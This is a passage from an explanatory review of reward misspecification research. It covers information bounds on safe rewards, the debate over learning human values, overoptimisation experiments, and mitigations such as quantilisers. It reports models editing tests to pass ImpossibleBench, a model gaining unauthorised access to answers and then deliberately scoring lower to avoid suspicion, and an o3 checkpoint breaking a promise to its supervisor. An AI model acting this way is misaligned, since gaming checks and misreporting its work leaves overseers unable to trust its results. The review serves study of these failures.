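1. Give each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then draw one label at random and let only the outcomes with that label be attainable. This gives the same probabilities as before. Each label now stands for an environment that the agent might face.
2. Look at the outcomes with a given label and find the one that the proxy ranks highest. If the draw selects that label, the agent will produce this outcome. The proxy therefore fixes a million favourites, one per label, and the agent's expected true reward is the fraction of them that are safe.
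3. The proxy carries at least as much information about the true reward as this list of favourites does. Whether an outcome with one label is safe reveals nothing about outcomes with other labels, so the information needed for the separate labels adds up.
4. A favourite chosen without any information is safe with probability 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits, the KL divergence between the two coins.
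5. The designer could make the favourites very safe for some labels and neglect the others. But KL divergence is convex, so for a given overall fraction of safe favourites, an uneven division never needs fewer bits than an even one. The total is therefore at least 1,000,000 × 2.33 bits.

When one outcome in 100 is safe, making every favourite safe takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits per label. Making only half of them safe takes 2.33 bits, less than half as much, because the designer need not control which favourites turn out to be unsafe.

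A safe reward function must give high scores to many safe outcomes, because any one of them may be unattainable. Suppose a utility's proxy gives its highest score to one excellent record of how the grid performs next July. If a heatwave hits or a transformer fails, no policy can produce that record, and the agent aims for the highest-scoring record it can produce. That record must also be safe, as must the highest-scoring attainable record under any other conditions the grid might face that July. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a contingency plan. If each safe outcome on an agent's list is attainable with probability one in a million, the agent will go through a million of them on average before it finds one it can bring about.

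The general proof uses the same idea without labels. If no outcome has an expected attainability above one in a million, the agent cannot rely on reaching just a few outcomes. Its expected true reward is at most the average true reward of the million outcomes that a well-calibrated proxy ranks highest. To reach the threshold, the designer must fill those million places with outcomes worth 0.5 on average, although outcomes picked at random average about 0.01. The half standard deviation in b allows for negative rewards. If no outcome has a negative reward, the proof works with the primordial value alone.

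The factor 1/p reflects how uncertain the environment is, not how much the agent can do. If the set of outcomes stays the same, giving the agent more policies can only make outcomes easier to attain, which lowers the bound. A larger state space raises the bound when it adds variation the agent cannot control, such as the weather or customer requests.

### Megabytes or millions of terabytes

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They call the total, millions or billions of terabytes, prohibitive.

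The theorem supports this estimate only if the baseline b is extraordinarily low. For the KL factor to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 10 to the power of minus 4.8 trillion. A designer only has to pick out some safe record, which takes about log₂(1/f) bits, where f is the fraction of records that are safe. If one record in 100 is safe, 6.64 bits are enough, however long the records are. The designer would need as many bits as a record contains only to write down that particular record.

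A baseline that low is conceivable if outcomes include every possible string of data, since almost all terabyte-long strings are meaningless noise, and an agent with an arbitrary goal might fill its logs with it. But an agent that could write anything into its logs could also produce many particular records reliably, so p would be high and the bound would lose its multiplier. The estimate requires outcomes that are almost never safe and that no agent can reliably bring about. Marklund and colleagues offer their figures as an illustration and do not measure either quantity for a real system.

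### Rewards that follow no rule

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, learning that people like one outcome gives no information about whether they like any other, even one that differs only by a millisecond in a timestamp. Real preferences are not independent in this way, since a short rule like "no hospital loses power" determines how people feel about an immense number of possible outcomes.

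Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows a simple form of generalisation in which outcomes are divided into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, the rewards of different cells are independent, and everyone knows the division in advance. The bound is the same as before, except that p is now the highest expected attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy can produce an outcome in it.

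This helps a great deal if cells are much easier to attain than single outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that they may not be. They consider deterministic environments where similar outcomes are equally attainable, so the agent can produce either every outcome in a cell or none of them. A cell is then exactly as attainable as each of its outcomes, and the multiplier stays in the millions or billions.

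But equally good outcomes may not be equally attainable. Two records of a well-run July might differ only in the wind speed at noon on the tenth. People would value them equally, but the agent doesn't control the wind, so in a deterministic world it can produce at most one of them. Suppose a cell contains a million such records, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. Then there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable. If no other cell is easier to attain, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

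A broad cell such as "a year without a major blackout" is probably attainable in nearly every environment that a competent operator would face, so the theorem no longer implies that a safe reward needs much information. The designer may still have to supply a lot, because the theorem doesn't count the information needed to define the cells. Defining them requires knowing, for example, that people care about hospital power but not wind speed, and somebody has to provide that knowledge if the agent doesn't already have it.

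### What the environment reveals

Both theorems also assume that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, so the agent learns nothing about what is desirable by finding out what is possible. This assumption is doubtful in a world that people have already shaped. For example, an agent that discovers a working power grid with backup generators at every hospital has learned something about its owners' priorities.

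Under the assumption, the true reward is still related to how policies lead to outcomes. Without that relationship, blind action would be worth no more than optimising an unrelated reward, and there would be no gap between the two values. The gap exists only because most uninformed policies lead to good outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues assume rather than derive.

In their special case, an agent that knows where each policy leads could tell the safe policies from the unsafe ones. They match the first safe policy with the first attainable safe outcome, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same for the unsafe ones. Suppose 90% of policies and 1% of outcomes are safe. If policy number 1,000 is safe, it leads to roughly the 90,000th attainable outcome, because about 900 of the first 1,000 policies are safe but only one outcome in 100 is. If it is unsafe, it leads to roughly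 the 100th. But the agent maximises r̂, which does not depend on this evidence.

The agent fails here because the designer fixed the reward in advance. If the designer could choose the proxy after seeing which of the million labels came up, the proxy would need to encode only one favourite, and the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion to fixed rewards. They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful to an agent with suitably limited capabilities.

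### Are human values too complex to learn?

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty more broadly, as a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". Training methods must compress rich human values into a simple reward model or a pass-or-fail test, and the survey presents reward hacking as the inevitable consequence of optimising that proxy. "Inevitable" is too strong, because compression does no harm if human values have a short description. Researchers have argued for years about whether they do.

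Matthew Barnett's forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes Yudkowsky's early statement of the pessimistic view. A person who wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building also wants her to be unhurt, along with many other things the wish leaves out. A finite computer program could reproduce every such judgement, but "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

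Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, questions this view in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. In the usual examples, someone writes down a description of a good future and forgets an ingredient such as consciousness or variety. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learns from examples makes different errors, and the faces it generates usually look very much like faces. She expects learned values to be imperfect too, but much less likely than written ones to omit something essential.

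Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in their essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that because nearly everyone in a society shares and understands its values, "they cannot be very complex", and that children learn them within a few years. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to the essay, quotes this argument.

The reply accepts much of this and guesses that a description of human values would take less than a gigabyte. If so, the independence assumption in Theorem 1 must be false, because a designer could send the whole description and make the proxy equal to the true reward. Even under that assumption, a gigabyte would satisfy the bound for b = 0.01 and v = 0.5 if some outcome had an expected attainability of at least one in 3.4 billion. The disagreement about complexity is therefore largely about whether the theorem applies to human preferences.

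A short description can still be hard to find. A 40-digit password contains only about 133 bits, but nobody can find it by guessing. Similarly, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes thinks that the innate human drives behind compassion might amount to a few hundred lines of code, but that nobody knows what those lines are. The reward models used for language models approximate the preferences of adults, not these drives. The two differ as an adult's sense of humour differs from the brain circuits that produce laughter. Byrnes leaves open whether reward models capture adult preferences well.

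Barnett argues that language models have already made the description much easier to find. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, at least when the outcomes were described in text. People could also get its judgments by prompting it, so developers could use a successor as a function that assigns a value to any outcome they describe. In Barnett's view, the complexity of human values shows only that designers should have systems learn those values instead of writing them by hand.

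This is good evidence that a reward need not omit whatever its designer forgot to mention, but weaker evidence that such a function would be safe to maximise. Barnett's standard is an ordinary person's judgement on ordinary questions, while the theorem concerns the outcomes with the highest proxy reward. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that current models can judge consequences presented to them, but cannot foresee all the consequences of a plan by a much more capable system. A commenter on Grace's essay expects any maximiser to find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality. The comparison with faces has the same weakness. A typical generated face looks right, but when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, the result is often nonsensical noise.

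More comparisons from people may not correct the top of the ranking either, because a reward function learned from any number of them can still reward means as if they were ends. Marklund and colleagues think future systems might learn to distinguish means from ends, but that doing so perfectly may be too difficult.

Grace also questions how much an imperfect reward would matter. The pessimistic argument usually assumes that one AI gains control suddenly and keeps its values forever. If people can keep modifying and replacing AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. Grace points out that the world already contains corporations and political processes whose aims differ from most people's, along with laws and social pressures that restrain them. A bound for rewards fixed in advance does not show how these forces compare, which is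 an empirical question.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that nobody disputed that an AI would be able to work out what people want. Soares objects that the debate about learning values misses the hard part, which is getting the AI to care. Pope replied that “AI is easy to control” was about the order in which systems learn, and argued that human values are easy for a system to learn and to use in its decisions, so it would come to act on them before it could destroy civilisation. The information bound cannot settle this disagreement, because it assumes an agent that already maximises whatever reward the designer supplies.

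## How far trained systems behave like optimal policies

Like the information bound, most of the theorems so far assume that the agent maximises its proxy. Real training only adjusts a neural network towards higher reward, and it stops when time or money runs out. The theorems could therefore all be correct but apply to few of the systems that engineers build.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, makes this objection in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which engineers commonly use to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods run the current policy, find which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjust the network to make those actions more likely in similar situations. Reward determines the adjustments, but the trained network need not represent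 reward or aim for it.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the act, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns how the button works. A pure reward maximiser would try to seize the button, but Turner sees no reason to expect this robot to want it, because the training never reinforced any thought about getting the button pressed. If the robot has come to care about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

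Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim.

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but the proofs require the agent to try every action. An agent trained this way would eventually cross the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for reward functions that are safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking a reward will reinforce. Turner has since called the power-seeking theorem correct in its narrow technical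 claims but practically irrelevant to alignment.

This objection doesn't rule out the warehouse robot's loop, because a robot can re-shelve a parcel forever without any concept of reward. If it happens to take a parcel down and put it back during training, it gets a point, and the next training update makes it more likely to do it again. The objection weakens predictions more when they concern behaviour the agent has hardly ever tried, such as the one wrong switch setting in a million.

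More advanced systems can also exploit a bad reward without aiming at reward itself. A commenter on the forum post *Physics of RL* imagines an AI fitness coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The coach might take over its own reward signal, or it might force the user to exercise endlessly. Reward itself is the goal only in the first case, but the second would still be bad for the user.

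### Would training favour an agent that wants reward?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, it will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. The two approaches get the same reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which Christiano regards as an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

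Steven Byrnes replied that the order of learning matters. In the agent's first few successes, reward and task completion may coincide, so it could come to want either or both. If it mainly wants to complete the task and already understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Other features of the training method can also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

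The essay is about agents that learn actions directly. Agents that plan ahead usually judge plans by a learned value function, not by the reward function itself, as Byrnes explains in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, so planning doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the maximisers in the theorems. The value function and the reward function roughly agree in familiar situations but can differ for a new plan. For example, many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would trigger the brain's reward system, but taking it is a bad plan by their learned values.

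A planning agent can therefore be dangerous even if it fails to maximise its proxy reward. The reward it receives after carrying out a plan will correct its value function, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit its reward function. These arguments don't establish what training produces, which may differ between systems.

### What happens as optimisation gets stronger

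Experiments can measure whether optimising a bad proxy more strongly does more harm, without settling what happens inside the network. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. They varied the agents' abilities by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation accuracy. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

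In one of the traffic simulations, the agent controls some of the cars where a side road joins a highway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks helped the cars merge. Above a certain size, the networks learned to hold back cars on the side road so that highway traffic could keep moving fast. This can raise the average speed even though a stationary car never arrives. For example, if nine cars travel at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average is 27, which is higher than if all ten travelled at 25.

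Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. Unlike the jump in the shelving and sweeping example, this one came from better optimisation, with no change in the proxy. The result supports Skalse and colleagues' warning that better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. It is weaker evidence about large state spaces, because a bigger network doesn't add states to the environment.

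In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for regularities in how the damage grows. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward r, and trained smaller reward models as proxies on its comparisons of pairs of responses. They optimised language models against each proxy, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the large model's scores.

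They measured the distance d between the optimised model and the original as the square root of the KL divergence between them. Two formulas fitted the change in true reward well:

- best-of-N selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that benefit as optimisation continues.

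For best-of-N, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where true reward is 1.25 above its starting value. The KL divergence for best-of-N is about ln N − 1 when N is large, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

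Larger reward models and more comparison data led to better results. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their true reward peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy, so size alone didn't make them exploit the proxy sooner. How far a policy has moved under the proxy can matter more than the size of the network, although larger networks did more harm in the traffic simulation.

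The rise and fall resembles the path through the polytope that Karwowski and colleagues describe, but heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on the true reward can also produce it. We can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right. The formulas also can't hold at every distance, because the values they give fall without limit, while the scores of many reward models have a lower limit. The "true" reward here was also a neural network, so the experiment measures how one learned reward departs from another, not from what people want.

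### Coding agents and the tests they must pass

Software tests are a common proxy for correct code. To measure how often agents exploit them, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created *ImpossibleBench* by altering tasks from two existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. In one version they slightly changed an expected answer, and in another they added a test that conflicts with an existing one. A solution that follows the instructions cannot pass, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

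On the harder benchmark, which uses real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) passed 76% of the tasks whose answers had been changed. More capable models generally cheated more often. Some edited the tests, some wrote special cases for the expected answers, and some changed how the program compares two values so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the right one.

In most examples of reward hacking, the agent might have misunderstood the task or found an unusual but valid solution. This design removes that doubt, but it exaggerates how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. It also tests only some of the theory. The tasks end, so they provide no evidence about policies that collect reward forever. The designers also know exactly what they want, so the benchmark doesn't test how much information a safe reward would need.

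More recent models show similar behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests.

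They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This policy did not maximise the task score. The model had apparently also considered how people might react to the score, which an agent that had only learned a habit of passing tests would have no reason to do.

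### Does the model follow the grader?

A model that cheats on a test may be aiming at reward, or training may have reinforced only that one trick. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents the process that scores its outputs, called the grader, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

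In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies tend to write code in the style their grader supposedly prefers, they are following the grader rather than the users.

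The documents have to describe both sides because of a problem in early trials. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required the compact style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and changed its code to match. A model that learns only what its grader prefers could similarly infer that users prefer the same thing.

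Let R₁ be the rate of a behaviour when the grader supposedly prefers it, and R₂ the rate when the other party does. The measure of reward-seeking is

ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive number means the behaviour follows the grader. Log-odds allow a fair comparison between common and rare behaviours. When the researchers tested the method on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader to begin with.

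They then studied four checkpoints, saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training. The gaps between the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to the documents does not fully explain the rise. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

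In a more serious test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
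| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The result also held for models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. On one coding feature, the gap in rates favouring the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat on particular tasks had apparently made these models more responsive to graders on other tasks.

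These findings fit Turner's account of the mechanism better than they fit Turner's expectations. The trash robot had no thoughts about reward, so training could not reinforce any. A language model is pretrained on text about reinforcement learning, so it can reason about its grader from the start of its own reinforcement learning. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, training will strengthen it. Turner described this path to reward-seeking but thought it was unlikely to dominate, and had not yet analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models.

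Højmark and colleagues' definition is also weaker than Turner's. It includes a model that follows the grader only to protect some other goal, and it doesn't require the model to prefer reward to a completed task. But the team cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

Reward-seeking does not appear in every model trained this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This failed replication is a reason not to assume that the o3 result, which comes from one training run, holds for others.

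### Would a very intelligent system know what people meant?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a different objection in *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* (2019), an article for *The New York Times*. She argues that in stories about machines pursuing badly specified goals to disaster, the machines have superhuman intelligence but lack basic common sense. In her view, a system clever enough to outwit everyone would surely understand that its designers did not want the disaster. By the same reasoning, a very intelligent warehouse robot would know that nobody wants one parcel shelved a million times.

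The system would probably know what people want, but, as Nate Soares objected in the debate about learning values, the hard part is getting it to care. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of watching a man queue for ice cream. An observer can work out what the man wants and how he will get it, but joins the queue only if the observer also wants ice cream or has another motive, such as wanting to fit in. Similarly, a hunter can understand what an animal wants and still kill it.

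The promise-breaking test shows that a trained model can state what its developers want and act against it. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint recalled from the documents that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, and the model had not had safety training, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in released products.

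Mitchell might answer that real intelligence includes sharing human values, but then a system could lack real intelligence and still be very good at achieving its goals. Byrnes thinks that kindness in current language models is some evidence of good motives, because these models learn to imitate people before any reinforcement learning. That supports Mitchell's optimism about today's models, but because of their training on human text rather than their intelligence.

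### Why varied training might produce reward-seeking

If o3 became a reward-seeker and Olmo 3 did not, their training presumably explains the difference. Researchers have begun to study this by asking which cognitive patterns training makes more common. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation within an AI that influences its actions. Examples include wondering what the grader will check and recognising a familiar kind of bug.

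In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

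The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a reason for this prediction. A simplified version has only a few quantities. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and g the extra reward that such reasoning earns. Policy-gradient training then raises the log-odds of p at a rate of

κ × p(1 − p) × g,

where κ is larger when lessons from other environments carry over. Meanwhile the model gets better at doing each task directly, so g shrinks. If g reaches zero before p has grown much, reward-seeking stays rare.

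Suppose that g adds up to 10 over the whole of training, and that κ is 1 for a single environment and rises by 0.2 with each extra one. If p starts at 1%, training on 10 environments raises it only to about 1.4%, while training on 100 raises it to about 99%. The jump from low to high happens at around 50 environments. If p starts at 0.1%, it happens at around 500. Similarly, in the full model, enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

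The conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward carries over between environments at least as well as direct skills do. Commenters objected that some direct skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over well, and that reasoning about the grader may take effort that would be better spent on the task. The post accepts that classifying every attempt as either reward-seeking or not is unrealistic. It also assumes that improving at a task directly does not help a reward-seeker perform it, although dropping that assumption would make reward-seeking more likely.

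In this model, adding environments changes what the network learns, even if no environment contains a new flaw. In the warehouse, by contrast, the extra state mattered only because the proxy scored it wrongly.

### Reward errors that help and errors that stall

Besides causing goal misgeneralisation, training under a good reward can stall. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a language model that answers a single prompt. Each response y has a number called a logit, and its probability π(y) is proportional to e raised to that number. In the simplest case, where learning about one response does not affect the logits of the others, policy-gradient training changes each logit at the rate

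π(y) × (r̂(y) − the current average of r̂).

The factor π(y) gives more weight to responses that are already common. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018, and the mediocre one's rises at 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16, almost nine times as fast.

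The policy can then almost stop improving. If the mediocre response reaches a probability of 99.9% and the best one has the remaining 0.1%, the best response's logit rises at a rate of only 0.0002. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be made arbitrarily long by making the best response rarer at the start. Training may therefore not reach the optimal policy in any practical amount of time, even though the reward is perfect and that policy is the right one.

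Giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 solves the problem, because only the best response is then above average and training moves directly towards it. The altered reward helps training even though it is wrong about the mediocre response and forms a hackable pair with the true reward, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Switching from always giving the mediocre response to giving the best one 5% of the time and a bad one otherwise raises the proxy return from −1 to −0.9 but lowers the true return from 0.8 to −0.9.

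The same mechanism can make an error harmful without any reward hacking. If a common but bad response gets a mediocre proxy reward, training can stall on it even though the best response still scores highest. Shang and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could make it learn only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding only responses that satisfied both constraints sometimes taught it to meet both. Both reward schemes tended to work when the constraints were about equally hard at the start.

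Such effects make it hard to judge a reward model on its own. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 different reward models, using another reward model to represent the true reward. Researchers usually measure a reward model by how often it ranks a better response above a worse one. Shang and colleagues adjusted this measure to ignore mistakes about responses that score below the language model's current average, because training pushes those responses down anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

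Shang and colleagues also prove a result that bears on the theorems about rare errors: errors confined to sufficiently improbable responses barely affect policy-gradient training of a given length. The Boltzmann optimiser found the railway junction's one wrong state because its adjustments depend only on scores. In policy-gradient training, the adjustments also depend on a response's current probability, so a very rare error may have little effect for a long time.

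How improbable the wrongly scored responses must be at the start depends heavily on the length of training. Suppose the proxy is wrong by up to 2, and the designer wants the final probabilities to differ by no more than 1% from those the true reward would produce. For training of length 1, in the theorem's units, the guarantee applies if the wrongly scored responses have a combined starting probability below about one in two million. For length 10, that probability must be below about one in 10⁴⁵. The bound is conservative, so longer training may often be harmless too, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

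In a neural network, rewarding one response also raises the logits of responses that share features with it, even ones the model has never produced. Training can therefore make an error likely by rewarding something similar, even if the network would almost never have made that error had it learned about each response separately.

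## What limiting optimisation or revising the reward achieves

A network that trains for only a short time may never find a rare error in its proxy reward. Designers can get similar protection by limiting how strongly the agent optimises. They can also let it optimise freely but revise the reward over time, or make the agent uncertain about the reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't provide this protection, because it leaves the proxy's optimal policies unchanged.

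### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's quantiliser as an error-tolerant alternative to a maximiser. The quantiliser starts from a distribution over plans that the designer already trusts, such as the plans people usually make. It ranks these plans by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximiser.

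Restricting a quantiliser to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q. If harm is never negative, expected harm is at most 1/q times its level under the trusted distribution, however wrong the proxy is. MIRI gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If a plan drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. A maximiser would always cause a crash if the most profitable plan did so.

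The 20-switch railway junction shows how this works when the proxy has one terrible error. Let the trusted distribution make all switch settings equally likely:

| Fraction q | Expected true reward | Probability of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.81 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.78 | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 0.04 | 95% |

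The Boltzmann optimiser never gets above about 0.65 in this junction at any optimisation pressure. It favours settings with higher scores, so the crash's inflated score of 1 makes it much more likely to be chosen. The quantiliser treats all settings in the top fraction alike. Its cap on probabilities also rules out the policies that avoid a KL penalty when rewards are heavy-tailed, since those policies make very rare responses millions of times more likely.

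The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If plans drawn from it have a 1% chance of disaster, the bound at q = 0.01 is 100%. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent quantilises each action separately instead of whole plans. Choosing ten actions in a row with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence ten billion times more likely.

### Stopping before the true return can fall

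Karwowski and colleagues limit optimisation by ending training early. Their rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy reward's vector and the true reward's vector in the polytope of occupancy measures. During training, the designer tracks how much proxy return the policy gains per unit of distance it moves, and stops when this ratio falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector.

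The gain per unit of distance is the length of the proxy's arrow times cos φ, where φ is the angle between that arrow and the direction of movement. The gain is above the limit as long as φ is less than 90° − θ. Because the true reward's arrow is within θ of the proxy's, it is then less than 90° from the direction of movement, so the true return must be rising. Once φ exceeds 90° − θ, the return under some reward within θ of the proxy would fall. When training follows the steepest path, the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule then picks the point on the path with the best worst-case true return.

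In the shelving and sweeping example with w = 0.42, the angle between the two rewards is about 22°. At the edge of the polytope, training turns to a direction 89.6° from that of the proxy reward, so the rule stops it there, at a true return of 13.6 instead of 10. With w = 0.43, the rule stops training at almost the same point, although continuing would raise the true return to 14. The designer can't tell these cases apart without knowing the true reward, so avoiding the loss in the first case means missing a gain of about 0.4 in the second. If the designer wrongly believed that θ was below 0.4°, the rule would let training continue to pure shelving.

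The rule comes with a bound on regret. If both arrows have length 1, regret is at most

D − d cos θ,

where D is the greatest distance across the polytope and d is the distance from the starting policy to the final one. For w = 0.42, D is 14.1 and d is 1.75, so the bound is 12.5. The actual regret on this scale is 0.26, which makes the guarantee very loose.

The rule prevented every fall in the true return in the artificial environments that Karwowski and colleagues had used to measure how often such falls occur. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Without the rule, the average fall had been only a few per cent at most, so in these environments the rule usually lost more reward than the falls did. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it when avoiding a fall is essential. A designer who can obtain some expert judgements of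 the true reward could use them to estimate θ, and the loss tends to be smaller when θ is small.

### Staying where the proxy is reliable

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy with some familiar behaviour in mind. They represent this behaviour by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

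Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under this definition because the two are correlated in ordinary traffic. The correlation breaks down once the controlled cars learn to block the side road, which human drivers rarely do. The definition is much less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackable rewards. It permits any error in situations the base policy never reaches, and it counts only outcomes worse than the base policy's as hacking.

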